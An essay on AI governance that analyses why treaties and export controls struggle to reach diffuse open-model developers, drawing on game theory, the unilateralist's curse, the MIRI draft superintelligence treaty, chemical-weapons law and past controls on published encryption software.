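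The punishment stops working once players can change their names for free. The cheat returns as a newcomer, is trusted, cheats again and earns 2 every time. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who won sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders by inventing an abusive boyfriend. When the group found out and expelled her, she joined another group, and later a third, where she told a new story.

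One alternative is to punish everybody by having all players stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. A cheater then cannot escape punishment by changing names. But a single typing mistake or malicious player also ends cooperation, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. A government would face the same problem if it threatened to ban all open models after the first serious misuse, because among many thousands of developers somebody would soon trigger the ban.

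Cooperation survives better if newcomers have to "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment for a while before others trust them. Starting again under a new name then costs something. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when names are free and people make occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does much better. Honest newcomers bear the cost. If a share α of the players leaves each round and new people replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to

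1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

With a tenth of the players leaving each round, that is a loss of about 5 percent.

Friedman and Resnick consider two other remedies. One is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich people would be more than poor people could afford. They prefer the other, a trusted intermediary that issues each person only one pseudonym per forum. With suitable encryption, the intermediary can check whether someone has applied before without learning which pseudonym that person uses.

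All these remedies work by exclusion, so they affect only people who want to be included. Many downstream modifiers want a good reputation on a hosting site, and participants in a paid training network want their rewards. But someone who downloads a model and runs it at home doesn't need anyone's trust, and would still have the copy after being expelled from every forum.

### Treaties that must enforce themselves

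There are fewer than two hundred governments, and they cannot take on new identities, but they have no higher authority over them. Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no state has to join a treaty and nobody can reliably force a member to comply. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying in than by leaving, and it must be in the other members' interest to carry out any punishment they have threatened.

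A simplified example with a hundred states and invented numbers shows how severe this condition is. Each state that restrains itself loses 3.5 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all hundred did so, each would gain 96.5 overall, but one state acting alone would lose 2.5.

Four states acting together gain 0.5 each. If one left, the other three would each receive 3 at a cost of 3.5 and would give up too. The state that left would end up with nothing, so all four stay. A fifth member would gain 1.5 by staying but 4 by leaving, because the other four would carry on without it. The treaty therefore stops at four of the hundred states.

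Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with two more elaborate models. When many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements can achieve little more than no agreement would. Small groups do better, a point Barrett traces to Olson, and neighbours do better still because they deal with each other often enough to return favours and slights.

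Treaties have gained members by changing the incentives to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned members from trading the harmful chemicals with non-members, and rich members paid poor countries to take part. When a treaty includes trade sanctions, a state prefers to join once enough others have.

Neither trade bans nor payments suit diffuse developers. These developers do not trade as a group, so a trade ban would have no target. They also cannot accept a payment as a group, and an offer to pay anyone who promised not to train models would attract people who never intended to. States care about their reputations because a state that breaks one treaty finds it harder to conclude the next, but this does not restrain a pseudonymous developer, who does not negotiate treaties. Barrett considers deterring free riders the hardest problem in treaty design,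 even when they are all governments.

Outsiders who cannot be punished also affect the members' decisions. If outsiders may spoil the result, members gain less from restraint but give up just as much. Whether they still think restraint is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that some outsider will do what the members agreed not to do.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models how likely someone in a group is to take a harmful step when everyone means well. Each person can act alone in a way that affects everyone, such as by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, the most optimistic person may still think it good and take it, and the others cannot prevent this by holding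 back.

One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could get rid of them.

Let p be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful step to be good, and N the number of people able to take it. Each person avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p. If they judge independently, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is therefore

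P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number able to act | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If the number of outsiders grows tenfold, each must be about a tenth as likely to err for the overall risk to stay the same. Suppose a state gives up 4 units of value by restraining itself, and gains 10 if no outsider errs but nothing if one does. With five outsiders who each have an independent 1 percent chance of erring, the expected gain is 9.5, so restraint is worthwhile. With a hundred, the expected gain falls to 3.7, so the state should not restrain itself, and the treaty would collapse before any outsider had erred.

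The chance that somebody wrongly takes a harmful step depends on how harmful it is. If the harm is about as large as people's typical error in estimating it, each person misjudges it 16 percent of the time, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent. If the harm is three times as large, each person misjudges it only about 0.13 percent of the time, and with a hundred people the chance that somebody acts is about 13 percent. The unilateralist's curse is therefore weakest for steps that are obviously disastrous, at least among people of good will. Bostrom and colleagues leave out malicious people, whom obvious harm would not deter.

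Before an AI model's weights are released, only the company that trained it can decide whether to publish it. Afterwards, each of the thousands of people who have downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards and post the result.

If a treaty enters into force only when every party has signed, and each of a hundred parties has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, the treaty has a 63 percent chance of failing. An agreement that needed the signature of every open developer would almost certainly fail, even if nearly all of them supported it.

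### How independent are the judgements?

The formula assumes that people's errors are independent. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept that real people usually share some information, start from different assumptions and do not know how many others could act. If a hundred developers all relied on the same test and always agreed, the chance that at least one acted would be 1 percent, the same as for one developer. If they formed ten independent groups whose members always agreed, it would be about 10 percent.

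Most modified open models descend from a few families, and their developers run many of the same public tests, so there are fewer independent judgements than developers. When a shared test is wrong, many developers make the same mistake at once, with none of them left to object.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If 99 developers each err 0.1 percent of the time and one errs half the time, the chance that somebody acts in error is 55 percent, nearly all of it due to that one person. Among diffuse developers, this variation matters more than the average error rate because no one can keep the careless person out.

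Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become more reluctant to do so. They might pool their information, hold a vote or defer to existing law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. But they belonged to one profession, and outsiders combining DNA at home were not a concern.

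People who cannot communicate can still allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, one of four people in the same position should act only if the expected benefit exceeds the typical error of the estimate. A stranger on the internet could follow this rule, but the careless developer in the example above would not.

Deferring to national law has a limit that matters for treaties. Bostrom and colleagues note that it moves the unilateralist's curse up to the level of countries, because the country most in favour of a step will be the one that allows it.

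Some critics think "curse" is the wrong word. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much recognised progress came from people who defied the majority. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past pressure to conform may have been so strong that some excess independence was useful.

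Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks that institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later tests are there to catch the danger. Armstrong expects the curse to matter for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, where no such safeguards exist. He thinks future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fits all three categories.

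Open models fall between the chemist's drug and Austin's rabbits. Nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public, so release is the developer's last chance to catch an error. But most harmful uses require further steps, such as breaking into a company's network, which the company's defenders or the police may stop. The unilateralist's curse is most serious for a model that could do great damage with little further work by anyone.

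### If states froze frontier training

Suppose every state with large data centres agreed to freeze frontier training by banning any run larger than the largest so far, while volunteer networks on the internet stayed outside the agreement and kept growing. How long would the networks take to catch up?

Without a freeze, the networks gain a factor of 4 each year on a 1,000-fold gap, since Epoch AI estimates that they grow 20-fold a year against 5-fold at the frontier. They would catch up in about five years, slightly sooner than Epoch AI's own calculation. If the frontier stops growing, the networks gain the full factor of 20 a year and need only about 2.3 years:

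log 1,000 ÷ log 20 ≈ 2.3

| Growth of networks per year | Frontier grows 5-fold a year | Frontier frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5 years | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10 years | 3 years |
| 5-fold | Never | 4.3 years |

The bottom row uses the slower growth that the latest large run, Covenant-72B, suggests. The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. If the gap were 3,000-fold, a network growing 20-fold a year would need just over four more months to close it.

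On these figures, anyone who ignored a freeze would take the lead within a few years. But the calculation assumes that the networks can keep growing until they catch up, and each would need to find enough machines to do so. The largest active network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data centre. Based on past volunteer projects and Bitcoin, Epoch AI expects that such networks could eventually train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than they used at that time.

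At the low end of the estimates, developers outside the agreement would grow 20-fold a year, reach a twentieth of the frozen frontier in about 16 months, and stop there. At the high end, they would pass the frontier on schedule. The low estimate is based on unpaid volunteers and the high one on people seeking profit, so the outcome depends largely on whether networks can pay those who join.

A freeze on larger training runs could help or hinder developers outside the agreement, depending on its rules for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100s at the end of 2025, with less than 2 percent of that total in the largest data centre. If companies could no longer use their chips for ever larger runs, some might rent them to anyone who paid, including developers outside the agreement. If the states also tracked the chips, those developers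 would have trouble getting any.

Developers using the same amount of computation would not necessarily build equally capable models. Slow connections somewhat reduce the quality of models trained across networks of computers. But better methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation each year, which helps outsiders most when the leading models are not improving.

If an agreement freezes only training, outsiders could get around it more quickly by downloading open models than by training their own. In 2026, the companies that publish open models were only months behind the leaders. If the freeze allowed these companies to train up to the limit and publish the results, outsiders could soon download models close to the frozen frontier.

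### Can one outsider undo an agreement?

MIRI makes a strong case against partial agreements. If only the cautious countries stop, the reckless ones move ahead. Members have to pay to monitor non-members, and small countries may stay out to avoid the expense. A few experienced researchers who move to a non-member country could bring much of the knowledge it lacks. A member that suspects a rival is getting close may abandon the treaty and start racing too.

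MIRI nevertheless concludes that an agreement could work without every country, because outsiders need chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could deny chips to everyone else, and the chips already outside the coalition would wear out. Under the proposal, members would move their chips to monitored sites and make it illegal for their citizens to assist banned research anywhere. If a project persisted, the proposal would allow sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or destruction of equipment.

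The outsiders in this plan are mainly states. Diffuse developers don't have a rogue state's territory, budget or large buildings, and most of them live in countries that would probably be members, under laws that already apply to them. Chip control would also work on these developers if they tried to train a large model from scratch, but it wouldn't stop someone from removing a published model's safeguards on one graphics processor at home. MIRI also admits that research outside the coalition could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, though it expects this would take a state with few chips many years.

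Outside developers depend on companies, which suggests instead that their progress would stall if companies stopped publishing models. Developers who modify those models would keep the last good one but could improve it only slowly.

Both conclusions can be right because they concern different acts. An outsider can undo an agreement only by doing what it forbids, so N in the formula for the unilateralist's curse includes only people able to do that. Thousands of people can strip the safeguards from a published model, so an agreement against doing so will fail. Very few can train a new frontier model, and the networks that might one day be able to do so don't yet have enough machines.

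The stall would depend on restraint by every company that could publish a strong model, of which there were about ten in 2026. If each had a 5 percent chance of publishing one in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 40 percent, and one release would be enough to supply everyone. However, nearly all of these companies are Chinese or American, and Mistral is French. Companies that follow the same government's order do not decide independently, so the number of independent decisions is closer to three. With three governments and the same 5 percent, the yearly chance of a release falls to 14 percent, provided that each government can make its own companies obey.

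## How do treaties reach private developers, and where does that fail?

A treaty on AI would bind only states, so it would reach a private developer in steps. A government promises other governments that something will not happen on its territory. Its parliament passes a law that applies to people and companies, officials look for violations, and courts punish the violators they find. If a country skips any of these steps, the treaty does not reach the developer.

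### From a treaty to a courtroom

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches private parties through national law. Article VII requires each member state to ban its people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, to punish violations as crimes, and to apply the ban to its citizens abroad. The United States did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

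In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a friend's child. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend burned her thumb. Postal inspectors filmed Bond at the house, and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon under the 1998 Act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. A judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the Act to cover a local crime that Pennsylvania could punish under its own law.

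Governments wrote the treaty with armies in mind, but prosecutors used the national law implementing it against Bond, an individual with a grudge, until a court read that law more narrowly. Nobody suggested that Bond's actions put the United States in breach of the treaty.

### When a state answers for private conduct

Under international law, a state is not responsible for everything its citizens do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts rely on them. A state is responsible when an act or a failure to act counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations. The conduct of its officials and agencies counts as its own. Private conduct counts if the people involved act on the state's instructions or under its direction or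 control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

The International Court of Justice had applied similar rules in 1980, after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The court found no proof that the militants were acting for the state when they stormed the building. But it held that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy, and that the militants' conduct became Iran's once its leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going. In 1986 the court ruled that the Contra rebels' conduct in Nicaragua was not attributable to the United States, which had paid, trained and armed them but did not have effective control of the operations in question.

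If a ministry ordered a company to publish a model, the release would count as an act of the state, but a research grant to the company would not be enough to make it one. The volunteer who compressed GLM-5.2 on a rented machine acted for no government, so any complaint about such a person has to be that a government failed to do something about them.

Lawyers call this duty due diligence, meaning that a state must make a reasonable effort to stop private people from causing the harm, though it need not succeed. Three rulings spell out what the effort involves:

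- In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia should have used all means reasonably available to it to prevent the Srebrenica genocide. What is reasonable depends on how much influence a state has over the people concerned.
- In 2010 the same court held, in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River, that a state has to enforce its rules on public and private operators as well as adopt them.
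- In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that riskier activities demand more care and that the standard can rise with new knowledge. It declined to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, since companies would then move there.

Suppose a treaty had obliged China to prevent the release of models as capable as GLM-5.2. Until the model's release on 16 June 2026, the Chinese government had full power over Z.ai. Due diligence would have required a rule, a test before release and officials to check compliance, and China would have broken the treaty by failing to provide them. After the release, China would hardly have been responsible under international law for copies in countries where it has no authority. Each of those countries would then have had the same kind of duty regarding its own residents, but a government does not usually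 breach that duty if it neither knows nor has reason to suspect what someone is doing on a home computer.

Every member could therefore comply with such a treaty, and the outcome it was meant to prevent could still happen. This is a serious defect when a single breach is enough to cause that outcome.

States have accepted a stricter rule for outer space. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, they are responsible for their own space activities and for private ones, which they must authorise and supervise. A 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, however careful it was. Governments could accept this because launches are few and everyone can see them. First releases of leading models are also few and public, so a similar rule could work for the developers who release them, but hardly any government would agree to pay for what its hobbyists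 do with other people's models.

### Resolution 1540 and its paperwork

In October 2003, Western governments had the BBC China diverted and searched while the ship was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exporting such goods, and its police cleared the company. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan.

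The following April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It forbids states from helping "non-state actors", meaning people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must also pass and enforce laws that ban these actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using the weapons, guard the related materials and control their export. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so no state had to sign. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the resolution requires them to outlaw chemical weapons in private hands.

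In August 2025 the chair of the UN committee that oversees the resolution said that 185 states had sent the first report the Council requested and eight had not. The committee had received 539 reports, fewer than three per reporting state in 21 years, and only two states had sent additional information during the latest reporting period. The reports show only which measures states claim to have taken, not whether anyone enforces them.

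Weak administration explains part of the gap. A small country may have only a few lawyers to draft its laws, and customs officers who have never seen a centrifuge part. According to a UN meeting record from 2025, the committee was dealing with 33 requests for help from 24 states. Its training courses had stopped for four years during the pandemic, and it held two in 2024. In a November 2025 statement on the UN website, the chair said 156 states had a named contact person, so about one in five still had none.

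The resolution is also a low priority. Governments without a nuclear or chemical industry tend to think proliferation does not concern them, and the Council has neglected the work. Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council, found in March that the committee's expert group had only six of its nine members. The Council had not yet agreed who would chair its committees, so Britain, rather than a chair, submitted the annual work programme. The next full review is due in 2027, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

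The remaining difficulty is that a broker can move to a country with weaker rules, as the Khan network did when it had parts made in Malaysia. The UN's 1540 Committee cannot fine a state for lacking the required laws, and it does not impose sanctions. Malaysia passed a strategic trade law only in 2010, six years after Security Council Resolution 1540.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 would apply to states that refuse to sign a treaty, provided that no permanent member of the Security Council vetoed it. It would also have the same gaps, which matter more for AI because the Khan network needed a factory and a ship, while someone modifying a model needs an internet connection and a suitable chip, which are available in countries that have not yet named a contact person.

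### Chemical weapons laws and their record

The Chemical Weapons Convention has stronger machinery. It has 193 parties and its own inspectors, employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. States must declare their stockpiles, as well as factories that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. For example, they must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War gas that industry uses for plastics. Compute thresholds for AI follow the same idea by requiring reports from large users but not small ones.

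The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best against governments' own weapons. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last remaining one that any member had declared. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents worldwide.

The rules for private people are patchier. In OPCW surveys from around 2020, about six in ten members had laws covering all the basic measures, about a fifth had laws covering some, and the rest had not reported any. Many of the members that lag behind are small states without a chemical industry, whose parliaments have more urgent business. Governments also can't enforce their laws in territory they don't control. Investigators for the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Islamic State group used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015, in an area where neither Syria nor Iraq could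 enforce its criminal code.

Members have also been reluctant to use the treaty's strongest tool, the "challenge inspection", which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because the accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

### A draft treaty that would reach individuals

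Current AI law uses thresholds too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these rules depend on developers' self-reported figures, which no government has an independent technical way to check.

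The most detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would run it day to day. Each member would have to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing banned work, so the obligations would reach private people through states, as they do under the chemical convention. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1998 Act under which prosecutors charged Bond.

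The draft sets three limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may further train an existing model, including any that predates the agreement.
- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over the code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list.

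The table applies these limits to models discussed earlier and to a typical hobby project. The fine-tuning estimates use the formula from the earlier comparison of training runs.

| Training | Computation | Under the draft's training limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens at home | About 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Fine-tuning Covenant-72B | About 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed |
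| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
| Main training of Covenant-72B | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The hobby project would need about 20,000 times as much compute to reach the approval threshold. Its owner could remove a model's safeguards without breaking any of the training limits. Scher and colleagues accept this. They count between 50 and 100 existing models above the top limit, many with public weights, and do not think anyone can stop people from using those. The draft targets only large modifications. For a model with 72 billion weights, the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow further training on about 230 billion tokens, roughly sixteen times as much text as was used to fine-tune Covenant-72B.

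The limits are much lower than the European limit because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they think present methods still produce harmless models. They call the numbers guesses that need more study.

### Registering the machines

Inspectors cannot see a training run directly, so the draft also regulates hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Each state would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the chips' location, type and serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

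Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the level that is banned. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that ordinary people would not cross by accident, and few individuals own sixteen H100s. A hobbyist with one gaming card would not have to register it.

Volunteer training networks would fare worse. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast cables connect them, or if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together", so a network spread over several countries is a single cluster once its machines add up to more than 16 H100s. Covenant-72B would have crossed the limit with its first participant, because each one needed eight B200 chips. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s on the draft's scale, so eight come to about 18. The participants would have had to move their machines into monitored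 facilities and get inspectors from two governments to approve the run, which a network that anyone may join could not do.

According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), developers could undermine thresholds based on cluster size by spreading training over small sites, and governments should respond with tighter registration. Such thresholds protect people only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless. When either condition weakens, governments can reduce the size of cluster that people may run unmonitored, but *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how this makes tracking harder and more intrusive. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns in their customers' traffic.

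Large data centres are easy to find, since one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues warn that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate, and their plan allows two years to find the smallest ones it covers.

### Research and privacy

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the limit on unmonitored chips just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, which is roughly what two high-end gaming cards provide. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers and doubt that they could, so they propose restricting research into better methods instead.

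The draft would let the coalition ban work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with decentralised training methods that would let superintelligence emerge outside monitored facilities. Members would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research. If a company in one country hired someone in another to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to act. A volunteer who had never trained a large model could be committing a crime by posting a much more efficient training program online.

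How much a treaty would restrict open-source developers would depend on its drafting. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same proposal, would restrict all research on decentralised training and on methods designed for consumer hardware, which covers much of what open-source developers work on. It would also have inspectors track where some researchers are. The November 2025 text drops both provisions and exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. It still provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations.

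Any country that adopted these rules would have to decide how many people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching only the 5,000 would miss most volunteers, but watching every amateur who might find a better method would amount to mass surveillance of programmers.

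There is some precedent for controlling knowledge. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Few people had both the wish and the means to do nuclear weapons research at home, whereas AI researchers publish openly and many of the ideas are already in public code.

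The loss of privacy would extend beyond researchers. Inspectors would see training data, which may include medical records or private messages, but could not take copies. Governments would collect chip sales records, offer rewards or asylum to informants, and push updates that make chips report their location. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but answer that a race to superintelligence could leave a few people in control of everything, which would be worse. That argument is persuasive to someone who shares their estimate of the danger, but a reader who thinks superintelligence is distant, or that the risk lies mainly in misuse, would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

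### Outsiders under the draft

The ban on selling AI chips to non-members would also cover private organisations outside member states, unless the coalition made an exception. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members, so that firms there could not undercut law-abiding competitors. Under its proposal, researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work could be arrested, and former AI developers would be paid to do safer research.

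Some outsiders that cannot sign a treaty could still take part in it. Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI. The nuclear arrangement works because Taiwan has a government that can give inspectors access to its reactors, whereas scattered developers have no comparable authority.

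The draft's article on "protective actions" covers private groups as well as states. As a last resort, members could use sabotage, seizures and strikes against a state "or other actor" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Inside a member state, the police would normally stop such a group. The difficult case is a private group in a country that has not joined and will not stop it.

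The draft justifies force there as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article requires an armed attack, and training a model is not one. In a 2004 opinion, the International Court of Justice also linked the right to attacks by states, although several governments have since claimed it against armed groups abroad. Members could promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. A strike on such a state would probably be illegal.

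### What carries over from chemicals and nuclear material

Chemical and nuclear controls track physical things. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, and its inspectors check whether the plutonium that enters a plant matches what leaves it. If some is missing, someone else may have it, because theft leaves the owner with less. A state that destroys a stockpile in front of inspectors no longer has it.

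Counting and supervised destruction don't work for model weights. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so a count would not reveal the theft. A company can delete its files in front of an inspector and keep another copy elsewhere, and the inspector may not know that a stranger has already downloaded one. The MIRI draft requires certificates of destruction for broken chips but has no equivalent for weights.

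Knowledge of how to make chemical weapons spreads just as easily. The basic chemistry of sarin has been in the open literature for decades, but the convention still works because a recipe is useless without precursor chemicals, equipment and skill. Published weights are closer to the finished product than to the recipe. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer. The largest open models need more hardware than most people have at home, but users can rent it by the hour.

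Chips are the part of AI that governments can control most like plutonium or phosgene. Ansari gives three reasons why computing power is easier to control than data, methods or finished models. Large training runs use so much electricity that others can detect them, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and they can measure how much computation a chip performs.

The comparison is still imperfect because a precursor becomes part of the weapon, whereas a chip can be reused for many training runs. The same chip can also run a customer chatbot in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon, so inspectors need to know what it is being used for as well as where it is. Chip smuggling is already common. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably entered China illegally.

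The tools for checking chips remotely are also the least developed. A chip could in principle keep a tamper-proof count of its own operations. Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to be present in enough of the chips in use. Until then, inspectors would have to visit the machines in person, which they can do in a few thousand data centres but not in millions of homes.

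## What happened when governments tried to control code already published?

Governments have little experience withdrawing model weights, but since the 1990s they have tried several times to control other software after its publication. The targets included strong encryption, a program for unlocking DVDs, a service that hides cryptocurrency payments, and the network behind Bitcoin. None of the software disappeared, but the number of people who kept using it depended mainly on companies, which governments and courts could reach.

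### Encryption as a weapon

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which encrypted email so strongly that governments had no known way to read it. He gave the program away, other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached Europe. At the time, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a State Department licence. In 1993 federal prosecutors in California began investigating whether putting PGP on the internet counted as an illegal export. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason.

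By then the export rules had become hard to apply. They did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. When the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about a textbook that contained encryption code, officials told him that he could export the book but needed a licence for a floppy disk with the same code.

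Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed, 2–1, that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the hearing, so the case never produced a final ruling on whether a government may license the publication of code.

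The export rules worked much better on companies. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying values on about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. For several years, people abroad who used ordinary American products had weak encryption, even though anyone could download PGP.

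After American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, the government in January 2000 let them export most strong encryption after a review. It also let anyone post encryption source code online after sending officials the web address. PGP still did not become popular. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), twelve people had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Most people got strong encryption when companies built it into products they already used, as WhatsApp did in 2016 for its billion users. Many browsers and websites also kept supporting the weak encryption made for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick them into using it.

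### The exclusion for published software

Two decades later, the same question arose for model weights. The Commerce Department, which now controls most civilian exports, does not regulate software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Encryption was long the main exception, but since 2021 the department has not asked for notice when someone publishes standard encryption code.

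US officials can narrow the exclusion of published software from export controls. Under rules issued in 2020, the Commerce Department controls the online posting of files that a 3D printer can turn directly into gun parts, even if anyone can download them. No comparable rule covers model weights.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights, as part of its Framework for AI Diffusion. The controls applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted every model whose weights the developer had published, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. The department also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. Each strong open release would therefore have freed some closed models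 from control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes extending export controls to open models. Its objections are that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that the files would still leak through theft and middlemen, as chips do. A government willing to give up open access could discount the first objection but not the second.

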